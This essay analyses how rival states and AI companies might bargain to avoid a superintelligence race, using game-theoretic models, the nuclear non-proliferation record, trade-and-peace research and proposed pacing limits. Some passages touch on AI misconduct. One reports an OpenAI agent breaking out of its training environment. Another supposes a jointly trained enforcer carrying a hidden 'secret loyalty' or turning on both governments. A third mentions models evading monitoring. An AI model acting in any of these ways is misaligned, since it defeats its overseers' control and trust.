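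A single laboratory for the United States and China, as Goldstein and Salib propose, would require much more. The two governments would have to pool chips, staff and technical secrets. They would probably also have to close their own frontier programmes or open them to each other, because either could otherwise learn what it needed from the joint laboratory and finish the work alone. Even then, the governments could keep the weights in one place, but a member that left would still have engineers who knew how to train a model.

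Joint vetoes would let each side block a deployment it considered dangerous. Engineers might, for example, encrypt a system's weights and divide the key between two governments, so that neither could run it alone. Each side could also use its veto to bargain for a share of the gains. Suppose deploying a joint system would be worth 100 in total and neither side can get anything without it. Each needs the other's consent, so they might well split the gains equally. But if A had a weaker system of its own worth 60, they would have only the remaining 40 to bargain over, and splitting that equally would leave A with 80 and B with 20.

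A veto is therefore worth most when neither side has an alternative, so both sides would have to give up rival systems and the right to act alone. They would also have to accept delay, even in an emergency. Delay would suit whichever side preferred the status quo, and that side could use its veto to demand payments for agreeing to anything. Limiting the veto to a few systems, such as those with military uses, would reduce this problem, but the two sides would have to agree on which systems it covered.

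If a neutral organization developed advanced AI, neither rival would have to be in charge. Ho and colleagues suggest a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international partnership of governments and companies that would develop or obtain advanced AI and distribute it, especially to countries the market serves badly. Their precedents include Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank. They also cite the Atomic Development Authority proposed after the Second World War, which would have held dangerous technology on behalf of its members.

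Such a body could give countries a reason to accept international rules, although Ho and colleagues call this idea more speculative. It would need a lot of money to keep up with the best companies. The more general-purpose its systems were, the harder they would be to distribute without spreading dangerous capabilities.

To end a race, members would have to fund the body, stop their own frontier work, let inspectors check that they had, and perhaps hand over their largest data centres. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring to be very difficult between rival great powers. Members would also be creating an organisation that might one day be able to overpower them. Its managers could try to seize that power for themselves, or the country hosting its data centres could send in troops. Spreading the machines across several countries, so that no host had a complete system, would make this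 harder but also make the system slower and more expensive to run.

An indivisible project could still bring people together. Carpenter describes the Bosnian city of Tuzla, which avoided major ethnic clashes during the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Its mayor encouraged people to think of themselves as citizens of one city rather than members of separate ethnic groups. A joint American and Chinese AI programme might create some of the same loyalty if both countries could claim its achievements. However, Tuzla's residents already shared a city, while the programme's engineers would start with very little in common.

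Joint control would also be easier to agree on while leads are short. A country that is a few months ahead gives up little by joining a common programme today. If it waits until AI has sped up research, the same lead will be worth far more, so its government will have much more reason to refuse.

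## Whether a winner can be held to its promise

A deal that rivals make while leads are small has to hold after one of them pulls far ahead. A country that stops racing in return for a share of the gains will then depend on a winner that may no longer need its cooperation. Fearon blamed this commitment problem for preventive war. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides would prefer a guarantee to war, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state dominates.

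### How much the winner has to guarantee

A calculation based on Powell's argument gives the size of the guarantee. Suppose A and B divide an income of 1 a year, and each year's income counts for *d* times as much as the previous year's, where *d* is less than 1. B can attack now at a cost of *c*, with probability *p* of winning all the income permanently. If B keeps the peace, A will be much stronger from next year, and B will then receive only *q* a year.

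The whole stream of income is worth 1/(1 − *d*) today, so war is worth *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c* to B. The most that A can offer this year is the entire income, so peace is worth at most 1 + *dq*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both by 1 − *d* gives the condition under which B attacks even if A offers it everything today:

*p* − *c*(1 − *d*) > (1 − *d*) + *dq*

If *d* is 0.9, the income is worth 10 in total. With an even chance of victory and a war that costs 1, B can expect 5 − 1 = 4 from attacking. Even if A gives B all of this year's income, peace is worth only 1 + 9*q* to B, so B will attack unless it can count on a share *q* of at least one third in every later year.

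Without a guarantee, B will get only what it is still strong enough to extract. If its chance of winning a war falls to 10 percent, a later war will be worth 1 − 1 = 0 to it, and A will not need to pay it anything. To extract a third of the income, B would need at least a 43 percent chance of winning. So in this example, peace can last without a guarantee only if B's chance falls by less than seven percentage points.

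Growth raises the share that B needs, because A's payment this year is then smaller relative to later income. If AI made the income ten times larger from next year, and the winner of a war also got the larger income, B would need a guaranteed share of 48 percent.

B's doubts about A matter even more. If B thinks there is only a 50% chance that A will pay, A has to promise two thirds of the original income to make up for it. If B puts the chance below one third, it will attack even if A promises everything.

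This kind of model has a weakness in assuming that a single war settles the matter. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the usual account doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. They model war as a series of battles with opportunities to settle throughout, and find that the desire for peace itself creates a commitment problem. Their objection matters for AI because an attack on data centres would probably only delay the leader. Once the leader had rebuilt, the laggard would face the same choice again. An attack is therefore less useful to the laggard than the calculation implies, but any settlement after it would also need a guarantee.

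### Why shared technology may bind a leader better than money

If nobody else can enforce a deal, the laggard might stay strong enough to enforce it itself. In Stafford and Trager's model in *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Because the laggard can still threaten to resume racing if the leader breaks its word, such a pact can work when the leader can't credibly promise simply to pay.

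Suppose winning a race is worth 100. A laggard that races has a 20 percent chance of winning and spends 5 on the attempt, so racing is worth 15 to it and costs the leader 20. Both would gain if the leader paid the laggard 16 over several years to stay out. But the leader keeps advancing while the laggard stands still. Once the laggard's chance has fallen to 10 percent, a new race would cost the leader only 10, so a leader that still owed 12 would do better to stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it races while its chance is still 20 percent.

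If the leader shares discoveries that keep the laggard the same distance behind, the laggard's chance stays at 20 percent. The leader would still lose 20 by breaking the pact, so it has a reason to keep sharing.

*The IAEA Solution* finds that when the rewards of being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The example suggests why. Suppose the discoveries on offer are worth 20 to the laggard and cost the leader 12 to share. If the laggard's chance of winning is below 12 percent, a race costs the leader less than sharing does, so the leader won't share. If the chance is above 25 percent, racing is worth more than 20 to the laggard, so it won't accept. The pact works only between those figures. (Below 5 percent the laggard wouldn't race anyway.)

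Nobody knows whether the gap between the United States and China falls within the workable range. Even if it does now, it might not for long. If AI began to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could soon become too large for the laggard's threat to worry the leader.

The pact doesn't require either side to monitor the other perfectly, which is an advantage over the race in *Racing to Ruin*, where late news that a rival has stopped can keep both firms racing until disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that stopping is irreversible, so a firm that has stopped can't respond if its rival carries on. A laggard that can restart its programme is better off because it can respond.

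But staying ready to restart costs money. Powell points out that a state may prefer fighting if it would otherwise have to pay for a deterrent indefinitely. In the first example, if B had to spend 0.1 a year to keep its programme in reserve, and could stop if it won a war, the share it needed would rise from 33 to 44 percent.

It is also hard to decide what the leader should share. A medical model would help the laggard's patients but do little to help its AI programme keep up with the leader's. More efficient training methods would let it keep up, but would also help it build the systems it had promised not to build. The United States shared basic nuclear safety and security technologies with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, but more complex technologies are harder to share, because scientists from the two countries have to work together closely enough to pass on their know-how without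 giving away secrets.

The technology pact is a form of power sharing, and it works because it leaves the laggard able to harm the leader. If the pact failed, the leader would face a more capable rival than if it had shared nothing.

### The nuclear bargain

The title of Stafford and Trager's paper refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they are not building bombs with it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

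The nuclear powers have kept their promise to share peaceful nuclear technology better than their promise to work towards disarmament. They have supplied many countries with reactors, fuel and training, which earned them money and influence. But all five still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after the treaty took effect. Disarming would have meant giving up their advantage, and the treaty's other members had no way to make them do it. A winner in AI might likewise share what it could profit from selling but keep whatever made it dominant.

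The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that civilian help has also aided weapons programmes. An enrichment plant can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb, and engineers who learn to run one can make either. In Stafford and Trager's model, some of this ability is useful, because a country that could never restart its weapons programme would have no leverage over its suppliers. But a country may also restart when its suppliers have done nothing wrong. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

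Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, concedes in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* that the non-proliferation system failed to stop several countries from getting the bomb. He still calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have". He expects that if more countries sought nuclear weapons, a good number of others would follow. This gives members a reason to stay in the treaty even if they're unhappy with what they get from it, since leaving could surround them with new nuclear powers.

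Iran's experience suggests that a country can make its ability to restart too obvious. According to Grossi, Iran's leaders boasted of having everything they needed for a bomb, including uranium enriched almost to weapons grade, while asking the world to believe they would never build one. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Grossi does not endorse the two countries' claims that Iran was about to build a weapon, but he deplores Iran's bluffing. An AI laggard that kept a nearly finished frontier system in reserve might alarm the leader in the same way.

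The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's record is weak evidence that sharing technology leads countries to show restraint. Many members never wanted nuclear weapons, were protected by an ally or feared sanctions. Most were also far behind the two superpowers, which kept building nuclear weapons. A pact on superintelligence would require major powers to give up a powerful military technology that has no ready substitute, and it is hard to find a case in which they have done so.

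Nuclear suppliers also keep some control after a sale, because reactors need fuel and spare parts, but an AI developer that explains a better training method can't take the knowledge back. This makes the gift more reassuring to the laggard, but it also means the leader can't threaten to withdraw it if the laggard breaks its side of the bargain.

### Making a broken promise costly

The parties could agree on a penalty for breaking the deal instead of relying on the laggard's strength. The leader might place money or other assets in escrow with a third party, which would hand them to the laggard if the leader stopped paying.

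The deposit would have to be very large. In the first example, A would gain 3.3 times the entire yearly income by withholding B's third for good, so it would have to deposit more than that. If AI were about to make the income ten times larger, B would need a 48 percent share, and the deposit would have to be about 48 times the yearly income at the time of signing. No country could pay that in advance. A could add to the deposit as the gains arrived, but it might become strong enough to stop before the deposit was large enough to restrain it.

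Where the assets are held also matters, because A or B could seize any deposit on its own territory. A neutral country might protect a deposit from both for a while, but probably not from a winner that could overpower everyone.

#### Small steps

Dividing an exchange into stages limits how much either side can lose by going first. If two sides exchange payments and restraint worth 100 in ten equal stages, the side that goes first risks about 10 each time and can stop if the other doesn't respond. For example, China could begin by halting its most advanced training while keeping its data centres, and restart training if the promised benefits didn't arrive.

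Small steps may also help when the concessions themselves change the balance of power, since Powell attributes breakdowns to large, rapid shifts. Handing over a few chips at a time, with something in return for each batch, is therefore less likely to cause a breakdown than handing them all over at once.

The arrangement is weakest at the last stage, when neither side has a further exchange to lose, and at any stage that turns out to be far more valuable than expected. If one stage covered the year when AI took over AI research, cheating then could be worth more than all the later exchanges.

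#### Inspection

Inspectors can establish whether each side is complying, but they don't give either side a reason to comply. Powell criticises theories that treat war mainly as a result of missing information. In the simplest of these models, a state that knows exactly how much its opponent wants always prefers to concede it, because fighting would leave it worse off. Yet Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it learned more about Hitler. A few days before the Second World War began, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

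Long civil wars are also hard to explain by ignorance of the other side's strength or resolve. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. Powell quotes Fearon's observation that after a few years, the two sides usually understand each other's abilities and resolve quite well. More accurate information about AI might not calm a rival either. If inspectors proved that an American project was close to a decisive advantage, China might attack sooner.

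Inspection is difficult even when the developer cooperates. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which could have helped other developers. Much of this evidence was also open to several interpretations. A rival reading the report would have to trust METR's judgement on evidence it couldn't see, and a hostile government would probably want its own inspectors.

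Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have. The evaluators would track how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. These figures would help check compliance with an agreement to slow down, but a rival that relied on them would still have to decide what to do if they showed a violation.

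#### Control over computing power

Dispersing control of computing power could give the laggard, B, a way to punish the winner, A, for breaking its promise. Some of the chips A's economy depended on might be in B's territory, or might need B's regular approval to keep running. B could then switch them off if A stopped paying.

In the first example, A gains 3.3 by keeping B's share for good, so losing its entire income would deter it only if the loss lasted at least four years. If B could switch off only half of A's income, the loss would have to last 11 years, and A would surely find replacement chips before then. Control over chips would work better against a leader that could be overtaken during the interruption, since it would then lose its position as well as its income.

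B could also abuse this power, for example by threatening to switch off the chips unless A paid more than they had agreed. An independent body might have to confirm that A had broken the deal before B could switch them off. That would protect A from extortion but give A time to build a replacement.

#### AI systems as enforcers

More speculatively, AI systems could enforce the agreement. People within a country can rely on contracts because the state punishes those who break them. States have occasionally created such an enforcer over themselves, as when the American states gave control of armed force to a federal government, but rival great powers have never done so. An AI system that controlled weapons or money might fill this role if it could be relied on to follow the agreed rules indefinitely. It could also serve as the confidential inspector that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

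Both sides would need to trust the system before either became strong enough to ignore it, but engineers can't tell how a model will behave just by inspecting its weights. Either side might also sabotage a jointly trained system, perhaps by giving it the kind of secret loyalty Davidson warns about.

They wouldn't have to trust it completely. In the first example, if A promised half the income, B would accept as long as it thought the chance of enforcement was at least two thirds. But this calculation covers only the risk that B would get nothing. An AI system with its own weapons might also turn on both sides, or hold everyone permanently to terms that suited two governments and harmed the people they ruled. It would be safer to start by letting an AI system control an escrow account, although a winner could more easily overrule it.

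### An attempt to agree on limits

The leading AI companies ran into several of these difficulties in late 2026, when they began to discuss limits on their own progress. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

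OpenAI argues that without shared rules, careful companies would fall behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when an AI agent broke out of its training environment. OpenAI says the pause set it back against its competitors.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's results the week before. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's on 4 December. AI companies rarely share this kind of data, as Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The exchange resembled the first stage of a phased agreement, in which one company takes a small risk and another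 responds by taking a similar one.

Kaplan supports shared measures but sees three problems with perplexity, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Perplexity reflects only pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage when rewards teach the model to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 on the pretraining measure, but o3 was more capable overall, scoring 149 to 137 on Anthropic's internal index. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

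The second problem is that a company could change its training to make the score worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, of the AI Futures Project, give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be highly capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the company's training methods and data and test the model for hidden abilities.

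Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce systems that depart from human intentions. He would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Even a limit that everyone obeyed might become harder to maintain over time. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's concern that companies could use the delay to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company that broke the limit could use these saved-up discoveries to quickly reach the point where it would have been without the limit. Any company could therefore gain more from breaking the limit the longer they had all obeyed it.

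The same discoveries might also discourage cheating, because the other companies could respond just as quickly if they found out in time. The laggard's threat in Stafford and Trager's pact works similarly. The discoveries could also leak to companies that never signed. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on training methods too, but they still think the proposal would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

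Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei has suggested using legislation instead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's principles, which include required risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators with access similar to employees', and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. An American law could punish American companies that cheated, but it would not bind Chinese ones.

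The companies could also add a financial penalty to their own agreement. Each might deposit some of its shares, which it would forfeit to the others if it crossed a limit too early. The companies that had held back would then own part of the one that got ahead. A court could enforce the transfer while the leading company still needed customers, banks and a government's permission to operate.

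## Whether trade and cross-ownership deter sabotage

If companies could forfeit shares to their rivals, countries could own part of a rival's AI industry from the start. A government with such a stake would damage its own property if it attacked the rival's data centres. Dependence on a rival's output could also deter attacks. If Chinese factories ran on American models, a Chinese attack on the companies supplying those models would also stop work in China.

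Let *G* be the strategic gain a state expects from an attack, *L* the value of the shares and trade it would lose, and *R* the cost of the retaliation it expects. The state holds back if

*G* < *L* + *R*

Suppose the American AI industry is worth 1,000, China owns 10 percent of it, and sabotage would destroy a third of its value. China would lose 33 on its shares. If it also expected to lose 40 to retaliation, it would attack only if it expected to gain more than 73. That might stop it from sabotaging a commercial competitor. But if China thought an attack would prevent the United States from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and valued that at 300, it would hold back only if it owned more than 78 percent of the industry, which is more than any American government would sell.

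The shares also deter China only if it expects to keep them. If China thought there was a 50% chance that a dominant United States would ignore foreign shareholders, it would attack for any gain above 57. An attack is most tempting when a rival is about to become too strong to restrain, which is also when a stake in that rival is least secure. A state could also sell its shares before attacking, although a large sale might reveal its plans.

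### Whether trade has kept the peace

Rival powers have never owned much of each other's AI industries, so the nearest evidence comes from research on trade and war. In *Causes of Peace*, Oneal and Russett (2001) studied nearly 10,000 pairs of states between 1885 and 1992, looking for militarised disputes, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. To measure dependence, they divided the trade between two states by the national income of the less dependent one, because that state is freer to start a fight. In an earlier analysis, they found that a dispute was 43 percent less likely in any year if both states depended economically on trade with each other.

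Peace might cause trade, rather than the other way round, since merchants avoid places where they expect fighting. Oneal and Russett therefore allowed for each pair of countries' disputes over the previous seven years, and found that trade over those years still helped to predict whether the pair would have a deadly dispute. For two neighbouring minor powers, going from a low level of trade dependence to a high one cut the yearly chance of a deadly dispute from 0.86 to 0.58 percent, a fall of 32 percent. A similar rise in democracy cut it by 86 percent. Disputes were also rarer when one country was much more powerful than the other, but this is weak support for keeping a lead in AI. The comparison was between an advantage of 1.3 to 1 and one of about 50 to 1, and the second is far more than either the United States or China could hope for by ordinary means.

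Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from 270 disputes and 14 wars between 1870 and 1938. Low to moderate dependence made disputes less likely, but very close ties made them more likely, even when the two states depended on each other equally. She found no effect of trade on whether states went to war, but 14 wars are too few to detect anything but a large effect. Some economists have criticised her for not controlling for distance, since distant countries trade less and fight less.

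Oneal and Russett replied to Barbieri and other critics in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (1999). Using the critics' methods on data from 1950 to 1992, they too found no link between trade and peace when they looked at all pairs of states together, but they did find one among neighbours and pairs that included a major power, where most disputes occur. The United States and China would belong to that group.

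Researchers argued for years over cause and effect. Two studies reported that conflict reduces trade but trade does not reduce conflict. *Trade Does Promote Peace* (Hegre, Oneal and Russett, 2010) found that they got this result because one omitted the distance between countries and the other did not adequately account for their size. After correcting both problems, it found that trade again appeared to promote peace. *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies* (Ward, Siverson and Cao) raised the more basic objection that models of this kind fit past disputes too closely to be trusted as explanations.

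Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, avoid much of this difficulty by using a change that had little to do with politics. From the 1960s, better aircraft made it cheaper to send goods by air, which helped some pairs of countries far more than others. The sea route from Lithuania to Iraq, for example, is 14,000 kilometres, while the direct air route is under 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so aircraft made little difference to them. According to *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of the researchers co-wrote for the American think tank CSIS, doubling the trade between two countries lowers their chance of armed conflict by roughly 30 percent. The opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia, led to the same conclusion.

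This is probably the best evidence that trade itself makes conflict less likely. In the same study, governments that traded more were also less likely to see each other as threatening enemies, which is close to lowering enmity in the race models. But a 30 percent reduction would only lower a 10 percent risk of conflict to 7 percent. The estimate is also an average over several decades of disputes, few of which involved anything like a rival's bid for superintelligence. *Trade and War, Revisited* (Ito 2025) finds that the link holds for pairs of democracies and is otherwise weak or almost absent, which is discouraging for the United States and China.

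Some of the peace attributed to trade may instead be due to other parts of a market economy. In *The Capitalist Peace*, Gartzke (2007) argues that economic development, free markets and similar interests between states all reduce conflict, and that they explain the peace usually attributed to democracy. Open financial markets could help because investors can withdraw their money when a government threatens its neighbour. A government that accepts that loss shows it is serious, and the neighbour may back down before anyone fights. Foreign stakes in AI companies might give governments a similar way to show resolve without attacking a data centre.

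### What a country expects to lose

Trade deters conflict less when a country has many other trading partners, because it then has less to lose by fighting one of them. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) studied military conflicts between 1950 and 2000 and found that trade between two countries made war between them less likely, while their trade with everyone else made it more likely. On balance, 30 years of globalisation raised the chance of conflict by around 20 percent for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart and had very little effect for countries farther apart.

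AI models are unusually easy to replace. If Chinese companies could switch from American models to Chinese ones within a week, their use of American models would give China's government little reason to spare American data centres. Advanced chips are much harder to replace, so dependence on them could be a stronger deterrent to sabotage.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders care most about the trade they expect in future. A state that relies heavily on trade stays peaceful while it expects the trade to continue. If it expects others to cut it off, the same reliance gives it a reason to fight before it grows weaker. Copeland examined 40 great-power crises and wars between 1790 and 1991 and found support for his theory in 86.7 percent of them.

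In a roundtable on Copeland's book (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), Benjamin Fordham gives good reasons to distrust that figure. Copeland studied only periods that ended in a crisis or war, so he left out long stretches of peace, such as relations between the United States and Britain after their dispute over Venezuela. He dealt with some cases in a few sentences, and he counted China as a great power in the Opium War but not in the Korean War. Fordham still finds the central idea sensible, because a state would give up the trade it expects in future if it fought.

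By that reasoning, *L* in the condition above should include all the trade that a state still expects. American limits on chip exports may slow China's AI programme, but they also lower *L* by reducing the trade China expects, which leaves China with less to lose from attacking the American programme.

The First World War is the usual counterexample to the claim that trade prevents war, since Germany fought countries that had been among its main trading partners. *Trading on Preconceptions* (Gartzke and Lupu 2012) replies that the conflict began in Eastern Europe, where countries traded much less with one another and crises regularly turned violent. The Western powers wanted to make their alliances convincing, so they let partners with less to lose from war make decisions for them. A similar problem could arise with AI if the United States and China each owned part of the other's industry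 but had allies that owned nothing.

Gowa and Hicks (2017) find in *Commerce and Conflict* that countries at war replaced much of their lost trade by turning to other partners, so the cost was small compared with their other losses. The historian William Mulligan puts more weight on leaders' choices. In his account, none of them wanted a general European war, but their military build-ups, colonial wars and ultimatums gradually turned economic ties into instruments of rivalry. Trade may still make war less likely, but these explanations give little reason to rely on it in a crisis.

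### When dependence becomes a weapon

If two countries depend on each other unequally, the less dependent one can use the relationship to make demands. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) models how this affects the chance of war. In the model, as in Fearon's account, talks can fail because of private information. Both leaders are tempted to understate how much a war would hurt them, and if both understate it too much, they fight. Talks fail less often when the two sides' combined losses from war would be very large, but the side with more to lose has to make the concession.

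By one estimate, China in the mid-1990s was conceding something worth 0.2 percent of American consumption to keep the peace. By 2015 the concession had disappeared, because the United States had come to rely more on Chinese goods. Tariffs would win back some bargaining power for the United States, but they would also make war more likely by reducing the losses it would cause. If the chance of settling a dispute peacefully is high to begin with, the best American tariff on Chinese goods is 8 percent, compared with 13 percent if one ignores the risk of war. The higher tariff is right only if the chance of a peaceful settlement is below 60 percent.

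Cutting ties in AI would involve the same choice. The United States could find other sources of the minerals it buys from China, and China could replace American chips. Each would be harder to pressure but have less reason to show restraint. The separation has already begun to affect overall trade. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, estimate that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of international trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China.

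The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call one way of exploiting these ties "weaponized interdependence". Networks for payments, data and supplies tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. CSIS gives more familiar examples of dependence as leverage, including Europe's reliance on Russian gas before 2022 and China's tighter licensing of rare earth exports since 2023.

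AI has hubs too. A few American companies run most of the world's large cloud services, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A country that accepted access to American models as its share of AI's gains would give the United States another hub to control.

Money held abroad can also fail to deter aggression. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total. The risk of losing that money had not prevented the invasion. The freeze also gave other governments reason to doubt that their own foreign holdings would be safe in a serious dispute.

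However, the power to seize a stake can make the stake a better deterrent. In the earlier example, sabotage cost China 33 because it destroyed a third of the value of its shares. If the United States would respond by confiscating all of them, China would lose 100, and it would attack only if it stood to gain more than 140, instead of 73. But if China expected a 50% chance of losing the shares anyway, perhaps in a trade dispute, the threshold would fall to 90.

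A foreign stake restrains its owner most if the owner is sure to lose it after attacking and sure to keep it otherwise. That would require identifying the attacker, which is difficult with the hidden sabotage that MAIM relies on. The host country would also have to give up its freedom to freeze the assets for other reasons.

### Taiwan's chip factories

The best-known claim that shared dependence deters an attack is about Taiwan, whose chip industry is called a "silicon shield." One company there, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and a Chinese invasion would probably stop production. That would hurt China's own economy and give the United States a strong reason to defend the island, so dependence on Taiwan's chips would raise both *L* and *R*.

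The factories deter a Chinese attack less as China loses access to their chips. Suppose the United States would lose 100 units if the factories were destroyed and China would lose 60, and China counts each unit of American loss as half a unit of gain. Destroying them would then leave China 10 units worse off, since it would gain 50 and lose 60. If American export controls meant that China had only 20 to lose, it would come out 30 ahead, before counting its losses from the war itself. The factories might then attract an attack, because destroying them would slow American AI much more than Chinese AI.

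The United States has loosened its chip controls several times, which should restore some of the chip industry's deterrent effect. TSMC is also building factories in Arizona. As production moves there, China would gain less by destroying the factories in Taiwan, but the United States would also have less reason to defend them. Nobody can say how much the industry has contributed to peace so far, because the dangerous sea crossing and the risk of fighting American forces may also have deterred an invasion.

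### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck facilities of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain again, this time with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that about six months after the March strikes, AWS's Bahrain region was effectively offline and the company had given up on restoring data that customers kept only in one of its three Emirati zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) also describes the loss as permanent.

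Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres do not show that shared ownership fails to deter sabotage, because Iran had no stake in Amazon to lose. Iran was also already at war, so it had less to fear from retaliation than a country at peace. But the Emirates had long been one of Iran's main trading partners, and that trade did not protect the data centres there.

The strikes show that drones can put a data centre out of action for months, but they provide little evidence about whether a state would attack to stop a rival from building superintelligence, since these facilities served ordinary cloud customers. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes the damage as a test of the region's multibillion-dollar AI ambitions. Even if China owned a large part of the American AI industry, a third country with no share could still attack it.

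### Investors who own several rivals

Cross-ownership might have more effect on companies than on states. Economists call it common ownership when the same investors hold shares in several competitors. Such investors gain nothing when one of their companies takes profits from another, so they may prefer the companies to compete less aggressively.

Suppose company A can take a safety shortcut that would raise its profits by 30 and lower company B's by 25. The shortcut also adds a danger that costs each company 10 in expected profits. Overall, A gains 20 and B loses 35. An investor who owns 10 percent of A and none of B gains 2 from the shortcut, but one who owns 10 percent of both loses 1.5. An investor with 10 percent of A would oppose the shortcut only if it owned more than about 5.7 percent of B.

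José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found that US airline tickets cost more on routes where the competing airlines had more owners in common, suggesting that common ownership weakens competition. Critics reply that the measure of common ownership depends partly on each airline's share of the market, which changes with demand and prices, so the link could appear even if the owners had no influence. They also question how a fund with small holdings in thousands of companies would get airline managers to compete less. If the effect is real, passengers pay higher fares because of it, and common ownership that slowed an AI race might likewise raise prices for AI customers.

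Several investors have backed more than one leading AI developer. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after the company's reorganisation in October 2025. The next month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia, which had already invested in OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, agreed to invest in OpenAI in February 2026. Google, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025.

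These holdings probably do little to slow the race. Microsoft's $5 billion would have bought only a percent or two of Anthropic, so by the arithmetic above Microsoft would still favour a shortcut that helped OpenAI. Google's shares in Anthropic came with no votes. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the developers, and Microsoft and Google rent out computing power, so all three earn more when their customers race. A fund that held only the developers' shares would have more reason to want restraint, but it might still prefer a race if racing raised the developers' combined profits.

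Few investments connect leading American developers with Chinese ones. Since January 2025, American rules have barred many investments in Chinese AI companies, although they largely exempt publicly traded shares. An index fund can therefore own parts of both Microsoft and Alibaba, which develops some of China's best-known models. But the savers who would bear the fund's losses don't decide whether their governments attack data centres. A stake would restrain a government more directly if the government owned it, for example through a sovereign wealth fund.

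Companies that agree to limit competition could face legal trouble. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for an exemption.

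American law generally allows a company to slow down for its own reasons, even if its rivals do the same, so the subscribers would have to show that the companies had agreed to slow down. A contract to pool profits, or to forfeit shares for moving too fast, would be evidence of such an agreement. A windfall clause that each developer adopted separately would be easier to defend, but the version that takes effect only once every competitor has signed looks much more like an agreement. Companies that wanted to share their gains to slow the race would therefore be safer if a law required or expressly allowed it.

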